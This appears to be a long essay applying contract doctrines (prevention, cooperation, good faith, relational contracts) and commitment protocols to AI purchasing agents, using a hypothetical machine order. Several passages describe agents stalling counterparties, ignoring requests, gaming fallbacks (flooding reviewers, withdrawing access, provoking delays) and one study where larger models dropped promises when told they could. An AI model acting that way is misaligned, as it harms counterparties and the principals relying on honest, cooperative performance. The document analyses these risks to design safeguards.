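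In November 2025, the UK Supreme Court held in *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury* that English law does not treat a condition as fulfilled just because a party's breach prevented it. Buyers had promised deposits under sale contracts, and their own breach stopped the condition for payment from being met. The sellers could claim damages for that breach, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price* reports that they could not claim the deposits as a debt. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025) summarises the court's reasons, which a formalist would accept: conditions should apply as written, predictability matters in commerce, and damages already protect the innocent party.

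If the food company stopped the supplier on day 40, the supplier's damages would be about $70,000, which is the $100,000 price less the $10,000 it no longer has to spend and the $20,000 the machine would sell for elsewhere. The supplier would end up in the same position if it could instead finish the machine, hand it over and claim the full price as a debt. But claiming a debt is much simpler, because to get damages the supplier has to find another buyer and prove each of these figures.

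Damages for prevention itself are less common in Australia. Catterwell treats the prevention principle as a standard that takes away the obstructing party's rights, and a claim for damages normally requires a breach of some other duty. Breaking the negative covenant is a breach of contract, so damages should be available, but he found no case where a court had awarded them. In New York, the buyer in *Patterson* had to pay because the court treated prevention as a breach of an implied promise.

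### Contracting out

Parties can usually change these rules by agreement, and builders and their clients often do. A typical clause gives the builder extra time when the owner causes delay. The clause also protects the owner. Suppose the machine contract charges the supplier $1,000 for each day it is late. The buyer holds up the supplier for three days, and the supplier then loses ten more through its own fault. With such a clause, the deadline moves by three days and the buyer collects $10,000. Without one, the buyer may lose the daily charge entirely and have to prove what the delay actually cost it.

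In England, the parties may not need to exclude the duty. Wicks explains that English judges used to state such duties as general rules but now treat them as implied terms, which must be obvious or necessary to make the contract work. The party that wants the term has to justify it. An Australian court instead assumes that the duty applies unless the parties agreed otherwise. The English approach can still produce a strict duty. The Supreme Court implied the term in *Duval*, where Wicks represented the landlord.

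A party can also give up its protection during a deal. In July 2024, World Energy signed an agreement in which Air Products promised not to act on the missed payments for a few months. In return, World Energy acknowledged that Air Products had performed all its obligations and acted in good faith. Zurn held that this acknowledgment defeated any claim that Air Products had prevented the earlier payments. AI agents negotiating extensions should be wary of such wording. If the supplier's agent accepted "both parties have performed to date" in exchange for another week, it could lose the supplier's best defence without anyone noticing.

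### A rule that an agent could follow

None of these cases involved AI agents, and the judges were deciding what firms and people owed after a deal had gone wrong. A rule of conduct has to work beforehand. The doctrine could be adapted as follows:

1. Before acting, look up what the counterparty still has to do and what it needs in order to do it.
2. If the act would make any of this impossible, or impossible on time, check whether the contract puts that risk on the counterparty. If it does, go ahead.
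3. If it does not, find another way to serve the principal. If there is none, ask a person at the principal's firm.
4. Before treating a failure as the counterparty's default, check whether the principal's side contributed to it. If so, extend the deadline by the time lost.

The rule does not depend on motive, so it is stricter than New York law. A firm might accept the stricter rule because an agent can check a schedule more reliably than it can judge its own reasons. But many agents lack the information that the first step requires. A purchasing agent that sees stock levels and prices but not supply contracts cannot know whom its orders will affect.

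The fourth step is much easier to build because the agent needs to run the check only when it is about to send a notice of default or cancel an order. The step also removes much of the incentive to obstruct, because an agent gains little from delaying a counterparty if the deadline then moves.

Applied to the machine order, the rule gives these results:

- **(a) Silence.** Ignoring the request breaks nothing in the first three steps, which apply only to acts. But under the fourth, the buyer's agent cannot treat the missed test as the supplier's default.
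- **(b) Revisions.** The agent may keep asking for changes, since the buyer has a right of approval. If the rounds use up the time for installation, the deadline moves. As with extra work in a building contract, nobody has to decide whether the agent was fussy or stalling.
- **(c) The test slot.** The agent should not give it away. The supplier needs a test by day 60, only the buyer can provide one, and nothing in the contract puts the risk of losing the slot on the supplier. If another machine urgently needs it, a person should decide and give the supplier more time.
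- **(d) The part.** If the agent can see that the supplier needs one of the controllers, it should not take them all. This is close to *Patterson*. If it cannot see this, a New York court would probably excuse the food company, because the buyer in *Patterson* knew where the seller had to get the houses.
- **(e) The change.** The agent may ask for $8,000, because the demand prevents nothing.

Case (e) shows a limit of the rule. If the promised motor has gone out of production, the manufacturer caused the problem, not the buyer's agent, and a supplier that promises a particular motor ordinarily takes the risk that it will become unavailable. The agent could therefore demand far more than $8,000 for consenting to a substitute without breaking the rule.

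### Legitimate competition

The trial judge's view in *Patterson* has some merit, because firms regularly compete with their own counterparties for parts, staff and warehouse space. If an agent had to consider the effect of each purchase on a thousand open contracts, it might buy too late or not at all. A food company that runs out of spare controllers may have to stop a production line, which could cost more than the packing machine is worth.

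The doctrine already permits most competition. Buying controllers and driving up their price, for example, makes the supplier's work more expensive but not impossible. The negative covenant is also limited, because it protects only the promises that a party actually made. In *Moorgate Tobacco v Philip Morris*, a company licensed to make a brand of cigarettes in Australia had promised to respect the licensor's trade marks for the licensed products. It then registered "Golden Lights" for its own cigarette, although the licensor sold "Kent Golden Lights" overseas. Catterwell explains that there was no breach, because the overseas product would not have been a licensed product.

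The agent will still sometimes know that it is about to take the last of something a particular counterparty needs. These cases should be rare, and the agent can often avoid the conflict. It could buy all the controllers and sell one to the supplier at cost. It can also check the food company's own copy of the machine specification rather than ask the supplier, so it need not reveal its plans. There would still be some false alarms, and a firm that buys scarce parts every day might reasonably negotiate an exemption.

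### Doing nothing

The more serious objection is that a duty not to prevent performance does little about an agent that never acts. In case (a), the supplier keeps its contract and gains time, but the gate stays shut. The supplier still has $70,000 tied up in the machine and an installer waiting for work. If the food company no longer wants the machine, the extra time is of little use to the supplier.

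When a party stays silent, courts often first find that it had a duty to act. In *Mackay v Dick*, the buyer's failure to arrange a fair test breached a duty to cooperate, and that breach also counted as prevention. Without the duty to cooperate, the supplier could struggle in a court that requires wrongful conduct. The duty not to prevent performance therefore depends on the duty to cooperate in the cases where a counterparty can do the most damage with the least effort.

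The gap could also distort the training of AI agents. If developers penalise agents for blocking a counterparty but not for ignoring one, agents may learn to ignore counterparties, especially as some developers' rules already treat inaction as the safe choice. The distinction is hard to defend in the plant example. The installer is stuck outside whether the agent locks the gate on day 39 or finds it locked and leaves it that way, yet only the first counts as preventing the installation.

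## The view that agents should actively cooperate

On the third view, an agent should take the steps that only its side can take and that the other side needs in order to perform, such as getting someone to open the gate. It should also warn the other side of problems the other side cannot see.

The best argument for this view is that helping often costs far less than failing to help. The buyer's agent can answer a message for almost nothing. If it doesn't, the supplier may be stuck on day 40 with a machine that has cost $70,000 and would sell for $20,000. Suppose suppliers think there is a 10% chance of this and expect no compensation. They would have to charge about $107,800 instead of $100,000 to make the same $20,000 profit on average. The buyer would pay that higher price on every order, including those that go well.

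Automation provides another reason for this view. A purchasing manager handling an order lets the installer in without thinking about it, and the contract doesn't mention this because nobody expects the manager to refuse. An AI agent that takes over the manager's inbox gets the contract and some instructions, but it may not have the manager's habit of cooperating.

### Two positive duties

Catterwell finds two positive duties in the Australian cases, the performance duty and the benefit duty. The performance duty comes from *Mackay v Dick*, the case of the steam-powered digger. Lord Blackburn reasoned that when both parties have agreed on something that neither can do alone, each agrees to do "all that is necessary to be done on his part". The buyer therefore had to arrange a fair test of the digger.

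*Electronic Industries v David Jones* (1954) is closer to case (a). An electronics company agreed to put on a television display in a retailer's store for 13 days. The retailer asked to postpone the display because of industrial action, without setting a new date, and the company agreed. The retailer then refused to set a date. The High Court of Australia held that the retailer had to make its store available at some reasonable time, and awarded damages of £1,086.

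Some judges limit this duty to joint tasks. In one case, an insurer had promised a rebate if certain policies continued for another year, then cancelled them because it was leaving that line of business. The court found no breach, since paying a rebate is not something two parties do together. Later judges have questioned the limit, and Catterwell thinks the duty should cover any act reasonably necessary to achieve what the contract requires. Under either view, the duty would cover installing a machine at the buyer's plant.

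The benefit duty comes from *Butt v M'Donald* (1896), where Chief Justice Griffith held that each party must do what is necessary on its side "to enable the other party to have the benefit of the contract". The seller of a butcher's shop did not own the land the building was attached to, and the court held that the seller had impliedly promised good title to the building.

The necessary step can be small, as in a dispute over the Canberra Marathon. A running club settled a quarrel with a Mr Cundy by agreeing that he would organise the next race, but it failed to tell the roads authority that the quarrel was over. The court found that the club had breached both duties through this failure.

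Both duties require only what is reasonably necessary. They protect only benefits that come from the contract, so a bank was not in breach when it failed to tell a dismissed employee about other jobs under a policy that gave him no contractual rights. The act required must usually also matter to the deal. A lender that had agreed to new repayment dates did not have to check that the borrower had filled in the direct debit form properly, because the borrower could have paid another way.

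A party can also refuse help for a good reason of its own. In *Secured Income v St Martins* (1979), the last instalment of the price of an office building depended on how much rent the building was earning four months after the sale. The rent was too low, so the seller offered to lease some of the space itself. The buyer refused, and the instalment fell to nothing. The High Court held that the buyer could not refuse "capriciously or arbitrarily", but had not done so, because it reasonably doubted the seller would pay the rent.

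### A rule for international contracts

UNIDROIT's *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (2016) state the duty more explicitly. Under article 5.1.3, each party must cooperate with the other when this "may reasonably be expected for the performance of that party's obligations". UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental body that works on harmonising private law. Parties can choose the Principles to govern their contract, and arbitrators sometimes use them when the parties have chosen no law.

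The commentary on this article used to treat the duty mainly as one not to hinder, with more active help in some circumstances. Bonell (2016), in *Co-operation between the parties*, a draft revision of the commentary, put more weight on helping. In one of his examples, a gallery buys a painting from a private collector abroad. The contract makes the collector responsible for the export permit, but only the gallery has experience with permits, so it should give at least some help. In another, a government agency hires one firm to build 3,000 houses and others to do the electrical work. The agency is liable because it fails to coordinate them and the builder repeatedly has to stop.

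An older example in the commentary is almost identical to case (d). A buyer orders oil for immediate delivery and then buys up all the oil on the spot market, which breaches the duty to cooperate. The numbering in Bonell's draft suggests he meant to delete this example, perhaps because it concerns hindrance rather than help.

Under the Principles, a party that cannot perform because of something beyond its control must also notify the other side within a reasonable time, or pay for the losses that the lack of notice causes. If unforeseeable events fundamentally upset the balance of a contract, and the disadvantaged party did not take on that risk, it can ask to renegotiate but must keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, a court can end or adapt the contract. An ordinary rise in costs does not entitle a party to renegotiate.

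### How much good faith adds

Good faith is a broader standard of honesty and fair dealing, and legal systems differ on how much help it requires.

American courts imply a duty of good faith into every contract, mostly to stop one side from taking away what the other bargained for. In *Kirke La Shelle v Armstrong* (1933), a company was entitled to half the income from revivals of a play. The play's owners then sold the rights to make a sound film of it, a medium that hardly existed when the parties made their agreement. New York's highest court found a breach because the film would ruin the market for revivals and so destroy the company's right to the "fruits of the contract".

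Reed Smith's *Another opinion from the Delaware courts* summarises two main uses of the doctrine that the Delaware Supreme Court described in January 2026. One is to restrain a party that has discretion over a central part of the deal. The other is to deal with events that neither side foresaw and that threaten the bargain. The buyer's right to approve drawings in case (b) might fall under the first.

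Canadian law concentrates on honesty. *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014) established that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performance, as Fasken's *Supreme Court of Canada expands duty of honest performance* explains. *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020) applied this duty to a party that had mostly kept quiet. Baycrest, a group of condominiums, could end Callow's winter maintenance contract on ten days' notice. It decided to do so months in advance but did not tell him. Mondaq's *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* reports that Baycrest accepted free extra work from Callow while suggesting it would probably renew. By the time Callow found out, he had missed the chance to bid for other winter work.

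The Supreme Court of Canada found for Callow. The court created no general duty to disclose, but a party that knows it has given a false impression may have to correct it. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies the Duty of Honest Contractual Performance* states that the parties cannot exclude the duty of honesty. If the food company had decided on day 35 to cancel the order, its agent could not keep sending the supplier cheerful messages about the installation date.

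English law has no general duty of good faith, but in *Yam Seng v ITC* (2013) Mr Justice Leggatt suggested that some long-term contracts, which he called relational contracts, need one. The law firm CMS quotes his description of a "longer term relationship" to which the parties make a "substantial commitment". In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), subpostmasters, who ran local post offices under contract, sued over shortfalls that appeared in the Post Office's faulty computer system, Horizon. Mr Justice Fraser held that their contracts were relational and that the Post Office had to act in good faith. He also listed signs of a relational contract, including a long term, mutual trust and heavy investment by one side.

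Many claimants have since argued that their contracts are relational. Lord Justice Coulson wrote of an "avalanche" of such claimants and noted that few had succeeded, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court. In August 2026, Mr Justice Pepperall rejected another attempt in *Svella v Virgin Media*. He held that calling a contract relational does not avoid the usual test of whether it has a gap that a court needs to fill. Solicitors Journal's *Svella Connect v Virgin Media* reports that he would use the signs from *Bates* only to check the result of that test.

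Nockolds' *The Circumstances Under Which Courts Imply a Duty of Good Faith* explains that, in a recent case about driving-school franchises, the court implied such a duty partly because the agreements resembled employment and heavily favoured the franchisor. A machine supplier dealing with one buyer for sixty days would have a much weaker claim to such a duty.

Even courts that imply a duty of good faith in every contract will not use it to create a new right. In *Anexia v Horizon*, decided in New York in August 2026, Anexia provided data-centre space that Vazata used to serve its own customers, including the company SAIC. Vazata complained that Anexia had approached SAIC directly, refused Vazata the terms it needed to renew its one-year deal with SAIC, and then signed SAIC itself (Eilender, Kissane and colleagues, 2026, *Court Dismisses Good Faith And Fair Dealing Counterclaim*). Justice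 Reed dismissed the claim because the contract gave Vazata no exclusive rights. He thought Anexia arguably could not take over a customer while Vazata's contract with that customer was still running, but that good faith did not protect Vazata after that contract ended.

The law gives much firmer support to duties to help a party carry out the existing deal than to duties to improve that party's position. An agent designed to cooperate should probably make the same distinction.

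### Macneil's norms

The legal scholar Ian Macneil gave the best-known theoretical case for broader duties. In work from the 1960s onwards, he argued that lawyers had built contract law around an unusual kind of exchange, the discrete transaction, in which the terms are clear and the parties' relationship hardly matters. An example is a driver who buys petrol at a motorway station and never returns. Most important contracts are more relational, in that the parties plan only part of the work in advance, depend on each other while they do it, and expect to solve problems as they come up.

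Macneil eventually identified ten norms that people follow in such dealings. Reciprocity means that each side gets something worthwhile in return. Flexibility means that the parties adapt their plans. Solidarity holds the relationship together and includes the belief that each can depend on the other. Another norm concerns the restraint of power, such as the food company's power to reject drawings. Other norms protect the plans and promises the parties have made, so Macneil did not propose to replace the contract with goodwill.

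His theory explains why silence about access on day 40 seems wrong even though no term forbids it. But a norm that people follow is not necessarily one that courts should enforce. Firms may be flexible with each other because they know a favour will not become a legal obligation. Whether long dealings work better with such norms is partly an empirical question, which a later section covers.

Macneil was describing people, who remember how earlier orders went and worry about the next one. A firm that replaces its purchasing staff with agents could lose this memory halfway through a contract. The UNIDROIT Principles bind parties to practices they have established between themselves, so a buyer that has always answered access requests the same day might have to keep doing so even if its new agent has no record of the practice.

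### Writing loyalty and equity into the contract

Firms that want more cooperation than courts will require can agree to it. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose that they write six guiding principles into an enforceable contract and use them when something happens that no term covers. The principles are loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty here means treating the other party's interests as comparably important to one's own, which is very different from an agent's loyalty to its principal. Equity means seeking a proportionate share of costs, risks and benefits.

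Frydlinger, a lawyer, and Hart, an economist, start from the idea that a party who feels cheated does worse work. They call this shading. It costs the other side money and is hard to prove, because the shading party still does what the contract literally requires.

To apply their model to the machine order, suppose a new safety rule adds nine days of electrical work that the contract does not cover. The buyer's own electricians could do some or all of it. Each day they work costs the buyer $500 and saves the supplier $1,000. If each party considers only itself, the buyer offers no help and the supplier feels entitled to nine days of help. Having the supplier do all the work wastes $4,500. If the supplier shades by 30 cents for each dollar it feels it has lost, the buyer loses another $2,700, for a total of $7,200.

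Now suppose the guiding principles make each side give some weight to the other. In a simple version of the model, each party's idea of a fair outcome is the one that maximises

(1 − λ)√*u* + λ√*v*

where *u* is its own gain, *v* is the other side's gain (each measured from the worst outcome for that side), and λ is the weight on the other side. The square roots make very uneven outcomes less attractive. At λ = 1/3, the buyer thinks it should provide three days and the supplier thinks eight. The buyer provides three. The parties now waste $3,000, and the supplier shades by $1,500 over the missing five days, so the total loss falls to $4,500. At λ = 1/2, both think six days is fair, there is no shading, and the loss is $1,500.

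Frydlinger and Hart doubt that the supplier would pay for the electricians in practice, because people resent paying for something they already feel entitled to. They accept the formalist's point that purely self-interested, rational parties would make this deal, since both sides would gain at $700 a day.

That answer is less convincing for AI agents, which may not resent anything. Two agents might agree on $700 and get all nine days done, though their principals might still object to the bill. In other ways, guiding principles might suit agents better than people. An agent can reread the principles before every decision, and a firm could specify λ. But the buyer's agent could still avoid helping by claiming that its electricians cost $1,100 a day.

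The evidence for guiding principles comes from a few cases. The most detailed case involves a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island and the health authority that hired them. Under their old contract, the doctors' workload grew while the authority did not respond to requests for more paid hours. Some doctors eventually refused to admit emergency patients, and in 2015 the authority suspended some of them from its hospitals. The two sides signed a contract with guiding principles in 2018. When the pandemic cut patient numbers by 60% in 2020, they agreed on shorter hours that let every doctor keep a job.

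In interviews, both sides credited the principles. But the new contract also came with regular meetings and a shared plan, and Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the principles. Frydlinger helped develop this kind of contract and advises firms on it, although he did not work on this one.

### Four duties for an agent

None of these lawyers or economists was writing about AI agents, but their ideas can be turned into four rules of conduct, ordered by how much they are likely to burden the principal. The duty weakens as the burden grows.

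1. **Reply.** When the counterparty asks for something it needs in order to perform, the agent answers before the delay holds up the work. "No" or "not before Friday" counts as an answer. The agent can ignore repeated questions and questions unrelated to the contract.
2. **Access.** When a step depends on something only the principal controls, such as a site, a file or an approval, the agent arranges it at a reasonable time. It may put safety and the principal's pressing needs first, but it then offers the next workable time. It does not do the counterparty's share of the work.
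3. **Notice.** When the agent learns that something on its own side will stop or delay the counterparty, it tells them. It also corrects false impressions that its side has created. It need not monitor the counterparty's business or reveal its principal's price limits, plans or other customers.
4. **Adjustment.** When an unforeseen event badly upsets the deal and neither side took on the risk, the agent passes on a request to renegotiate and discusses it seriously. The agent does not have to agree, and any concession stays within its authority. The counterparty keeps performing in the meantime if it can.

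The standard for reasonable cooperation may be stricter for software than for people. A manager with 500 emails might reasonably take three days to answer a request. An agent that reads every message within seconds has less excuse for such a delay, although it may still have to wait for a person, such as a plant manager, to respond.

The rules give these results for the machine order:

- **(a) Silence.** The agent must answer and arrange access by day 46. It cannot ask for a discount in return, because the supplier is already entitled to access. This remains true if the $85,000 rival machine appears.
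- **(b) Revisions.** The agent should raise all its objections at once and say what would satisfy them. It can insist on a real defect but should not reject drawings arbitrarily, a standard borrowed from the office-building case.
- **(c) The test slot.** The agent should keep the slot for the supplier. If an emergency takes it, the agent should tell the supplier at once and offer the next one, with a later deadline. The retailer in *Electronic Industries* had to do much the same.
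- **(d) The part.** If the agent knows that the supplier needs a controller, it should leave one or offer to sell one on. It has no duty to search the market on the supplier's behalf.
- **(e) The change.** The agent must answer, but it can ask for $8,000. A more expensive motor is an ordinary cost of a fixed-price contract. If the motor has gone out of production and neither side took on that risk, the agent should base its demand on what the substitute costs the buyer, not on the supplier's lack of alternatives.

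### Whose side the agent is on

Helping the counterparty often doesn't conflict with serving the principal, so the obvious objection that it divides the agent's loyalty doesn't always hold. If the food company's contract requires it to provide access, an agent that provides access is keeping its principal's promise.

The conflict arises where the principal's legal duties end. An English court might decide that the food company had no duty to discuss a new price. An agent that offered a new price anyway, because its developer had trained it to be fair, would be giving away its principal's money. Duties to reply, give access and give notice therefore make better defaults than a duty to adjust terms, which should depend on the contract or the principal's instructions. Firms that want their agents to go further can adopt the UNIDROIT Principles or write their own guiding principles into the contract.

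A principal might also tell its agent to ignore the supplier and let the deadline pass. The agent could at least tell the supplier that it cannot handle the request. This reveals nothing about the principal's plans, and the supplier can then call the plant instead of waiting.

### Taking advantage of a helpful agent

Counterparties can abuse cooperation. The supplier's agent could invent an emergency to learn when the food company's production line will be idle, then use that information in a price negotiation. It could also send 200 requests and blame its own delay on the one that got no answer. Callow did free work for Baycrest, which accepted it. He won because Baycrest had misled him, and his generosity alone would not have entitled him to compensation.

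Australian courts already limit the duty to cooperate in ways that would help an agent. A party might not have to do things that the other side is likely to use against it for purposes outside the contract, or accept burdens out of proportion to what it gets from the deal. An agent could apply these limits by checking which step in the contract a request is for and providing only what that step needs. For example, it could hand over a gate code for Tuesday morning without sending the plant's full schedule. It is uncertain whether current models can keep to such limits under pressure, and a later section covers experiments in which counterparties manipulate agents.

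It is better for an agent to match its level of trust to the harm a mistake could cause than to refuse all help. The agent can answer a routine question immediately, but should verify a request for money or confidential data with a person. Refusing all help would be safer against a dishonest supplier but would make it hard to complete an order with an honest one.

### The problem of vagueness

The formalist objection from earlier is stronger against positive duties. A court can usually tell whether a buyer outbid its seller for four houses, but deciding how much help was enough is harder. Catterwell, who supports these duties, counts more than 25 Australian judgments on cooperation and prevention since 2020, and calls the law "rich with uncertainty and ripe for litigation". In one case, a claim about exploring a mining site failed because nobody could have said, when the parties signed, how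 much exploration would be reasonable.

Two AI agents could make this worse, because each might interpret "reasonable" in its own principal's favour and produce a long, plausible argument for that interpretation.

Some of the four duties are vaguer than others, however. An agent can check whether it has answered a message, and the schedule shows that the installer needs access by day 46. Notice is harder to check, because it depends on what the agent knew and whether it should have seen that the fact mattered. Adjustment is the vaguest, since careful people could disagree about whether an event upset the deal badly enough to require it. The parties could remove most of the remaining doubt about replies and access by agreeing on times before the work starts.

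## The view that protocols should replace duties

On the fourth view, a contract between firms should set deadlines and specify what happens automatically when someone misses one, in a form that both sides' software can read and act on. For example, if the buyer's agent has not granted site access within two days of the request, the system could call the plant manager. If the manager doesn't respond either, the test deadline could move.

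Protocols appeal mainly because the supplier no longer needs to know what kind of agent it is dealing with. It cannot inspect the food company's agent, and a lawsuit would come too late to save the test slot on day 58. A fallback triggered by a deadline works the same way whether the agent is stalling, confused or switched off. The buyer's agent can also stay entirely loyal to its principal, because it never has to weigh the supplier's interests.

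Good design can sometimes make hindrance impossible. If the plant's entry system issues the installer's pass, the buyer's agent has no request to ignore. In other cases, design can make hindrance unprofitable, for example by moving the deadline. It can also end hindrance sooner, for example through a call to the manager on day 42.

### Controls that do not depend on fear

Desai and Riedl make the general case for controlling agents through engineering. Since liability does not deter software, they treat agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. An agent can buy something only if the seller's and the bank's systems accept its request.

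Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. A price war between two sellers' pricing programs has left the cheapest copy at $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment, which stops the purchase without anyone having to train the agent to be thrifty. Online marketplaces add escrow, ratings and refunds, and can shut out an agent whose orders cause too many disputes. Desai and Riedl think such systems could make software meet some of the aims of agency law more reliably than the law makes people meet them.

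These examples mostly concern purchases that take minutes, and they protect people from bad payments more than from counterparties who hinder them. Desai and Riedl also don't want engineering to replace duties altogether, since they call for developers to train agents in loyalty. But their approach can be extended to a sixty-day order if software can track what each side owes.

### Commitments that software can track

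The computer scientist Munindar Singh has worked on this problem since the 1990s. Researchers in artificial intelligence used to mean an agent's attachment to its own plan when they wrote of "commitment". Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, uses the word for a relationship between two parties, written

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor owes the creditor the consequent (the promised result) if the antecedent (the triggering condition) comes about.

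Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, define the states of a commitment precisely enough for software to work them out from a database of events. In one of their examples, a merchant quotes a price and commits to ship the goods within five days of payment, provided the customer pays within ten days of the quote. The commitment can be in these states:

- **Created:** the merchant has sent the quote.
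- **Detached:** the customer has paid in time, so the merchant now owes the goods unconditionally.
- **Discharged:** the merchant has shipped in time.
- **Violated:** the customer paid in time, but five days have passed without a shipment.
- **Expired:** ten days have passed without payment, so the merchant owes nothing.

The creditor can release the debtor or assign the benefit to someone else. The debtor can delegate the work or cancel, although cancelling a detached commitment breaks the protocol. A commitment can also belong to a wider organisation that enforces it, as when eBay penalises a seller who does not ship.

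For Singh, an agent complies unless it ends up owing a detached commitment that it failed to discharge. Its beliefs and intentions don't matter, which avoids much of the trouble courts have with motive.

Singh's idea predates language models, but current agents can use it. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had teams of language-model agents delegate work through commitments. The delegating agent was responsible for monitoring the work and dealing with failures. Their method scored up to 18.7 points higher than other ways of coordinating the same tasks. However, the agents shared a goal, and an agent whose helper failed could choose a different helper. A supplier that has half-built a machine to one buyer's dimensions can't switch to a different buyer in the same way.

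The software also needs to keep the state of each commitment somewhere safer than an agent's memory of a conversation. In a simulated workplace, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models and those that reason at length dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. If the buyer's agent behaved like the larger models, a mistaken message from the installer's agent could make it drop the supplier's request. A ledger with a rule that only the creditor can release a promise would prevent this.

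### Writing the site-access step

In Cupid's notation, the food company's commitment might look like this:

```
commitment SiteAccess buyer to supplier
create Contract
detach AccessRequest [, Contract + 42]
discharge AccessWindow [, AccessRequest + 2]
  where firstDay <= 46 and days >= 12
```

The supplier must ask before day 42, and the buyer then has two days to offer at least twelve days on site, starting by day 46. Only an offer fulfills the commitment, so replying with a question is not enough.

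The supplier's agent asks on day 40. If it has no offer by day 42, the commitment is violated, which can trigger another commitment. (Chopra and Singh's merchant, for instance, owes a 110% refund if it fails to ship.) The parties could agree on these fallbacks, in order:

1. **Referral to a person.** The system calls the plant manager, who has until day 44 to offer a window.
2. **Automatic approval.** If the manager does not respond, the entry system issues the installer a pass for days 46 to 57. The parties should include this step only if the installer can safely work without an escort.
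3. **More time and release from escrow.** If the installer still cannot get in, the test deadline moves to the first slot that leaves twelve days for installation. An escrow provider, which has held the $100,000 price since the start, pays the supplier $800 for each day the installer waits.

*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that never treats silence or a missed deadline as agreement to new terms. The system does allow options that the parties approved in advance, such as a two-day extension after a transport disruption. The software checks who is using the option, whether the triggering event happened and how often the party has already used it. By the same logic, the original contract could provide for automatic approval, so that silence on day 44 opens the gate, but silence could not approve a different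 motor.

Wang and colleagues also address changes to a contract already under way. In their main example, a road closure delays a delivery and the parties set a new date. The software then lists every outstanding obligation, including a payment not yet due, and rejects the change if it leaves any of them unresolved. In test cases designed to challenge this check, outcomes were correct 74% of the time with it and 32% without it. If the food company and the supplier rescheduled the machine's test, a check like this would stop them leaving the old payment terms in doubt.

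### The five layers of a social harness

A commitment is of little use if an agent can deny having received a request or pretend to be someone else. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, propose software to manage an agent's dealings with other people's agents. They call it a social harness, to distinguish it from the software that connects an agent to its own principal. It has five layers:

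| Layer | Purpose | Use in the machine order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable identities | Prevent impersonation | The supplier's agent signs its access request, so the plant knows who sent it. |
| 2. Reliable, ordered communication | Prevent lost or conflicting messages | Both sides see the same messages in the same order. |
| 3. Personal firewalls | Detect invalid or manipulative messages | The buyer's agent checks that the sender may ask for access before it replies. |
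| 4. Shared norms and contracts | Detect departures from the agreed procedure | Each agent can tell that a reply is overdue, or that the other side has no right to postpone the test. |
| 5. Institutions | Investigate afterwards and impose consequences | An investigator reads the signed records, and a marketplace can suspend an agent. |

The fourth layer matters most for hindrance. Chugh and colleagues found in their experiments that one agent often got a meeting postponed by making excuses, because nobody had specified who could postpone it. They want agents that handle valuable tasks to follow formal contracts, which engineers can analyse in advance for *liveness*, meaning that the process eventually makes progress even if someone tries to stall it.

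The drawing approval in case (b) would fail such an analysis because the buyer can ask for a revision every time the supplier submits a drawing. A limit of three rounds, followed by a decision from an independent engineer, would end the cycle.

### Shared rules between firms

The upper layers need rules that several firms accept. Reid and colleagues set out controls for agents of different organisations that operate under a common agreement:

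- **Standards of conduct.** The contract or marketplace defines acceptable behaviour, so that developers can design for it and arbitrators can apply it.
- **Rollback and clearance periods.** People get time to cancel or stop a large commitment. In one example, a firm cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent had checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. A clearance period could let someone stop it.
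- **Reputation.** Counterparties can see how an agent behaved in earlier deals. This requires a lasting identity, or a badly behaved agent could return under a new one.
- **Dispute clauses.** The agreement names arbitrators, says what evidence they will accept and settles how they should interpret disputed terms.

They also suggest smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreed step when a condition is met, and cryptographic proofs, which let a firm show that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

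Arbitrators also need to know what the agents agreed to. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is developing the Legal Context Protocol with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. In the AAA's May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, AAA president Bridget McCormack explains that the protocol puts a deal's legal terms at a known web address where agents can find and verify them. It then stores a hash of the terms, a short code computed from the text, with the payment. Changing the text changes the code, so neither side can later substitute a different version.

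McCormack gives the example of a purchasing agent that, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause making its firm cover claims caused by its suppliers' own conduct. The agent completes 12,000 transactions in one weekend. On Monday the firm starts accepting the goods and paying the invoices, and by the time anyone notices, it has legally approved most of the deals by taking their benefits. A clear record of the terms and the agent's authority would make the dispute much simpler to resolve.

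The protocol would not prevent that mistake, and McCormack says it does not settle questions of performance or authority. A dispute clause is also optional. For the machine order, the hash could prove that the contract contained the access commitment but not that anyone opened the gate. In a paper summarised by AAA-ICDR, McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman argue that firms should build this infrastructure deliberately because the market is unlikely to produce it on its own.

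### Exploiting the fallbacks

A fallback gives agents something new to exploit. If the contract treats drawings as approved after five days of silence, the supplier's agent could submit 400 pages just before the plant closes for a holiday and get approval for a machine that does not fit. If questions can be referred to a person, the buyer's agent could send the plant manager every small one until the access request is one of 500 unread messages.

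Rollback periods can cause the delays they are meant to prevent. If the buyer's agent can cancel any booking within 48 hours, it could grant access on day 42 and withdraw it on day 44, after the installer has turned down other work.

Payments for delay are hard to set. Suppose the $85,000 rival machine is available, the contract lets the buyer cancel if there is no test by day 60, and the only fallback is for the buyer to pay $800 for each day the installer waits. One day's delay past day 46 then costs the buyer $800 but saves it $15,000 by letting it cancel and buy the rival machine. A payment of $16,000 would remove the buyer's incentive to delay, but a supplier that loses only $800 from a day's wait would then gain $15,200 by provoking a delay, perhaps by sending its request in a format that the buyer's agent is likely to misfile.

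Extending the supplier's deadline when the other party causes a delay works better. The prevention principle has the same effect, but a protocol can extend the deadline without a lawsuit. The escrow payment then has to cover only the supplier's waiting time.

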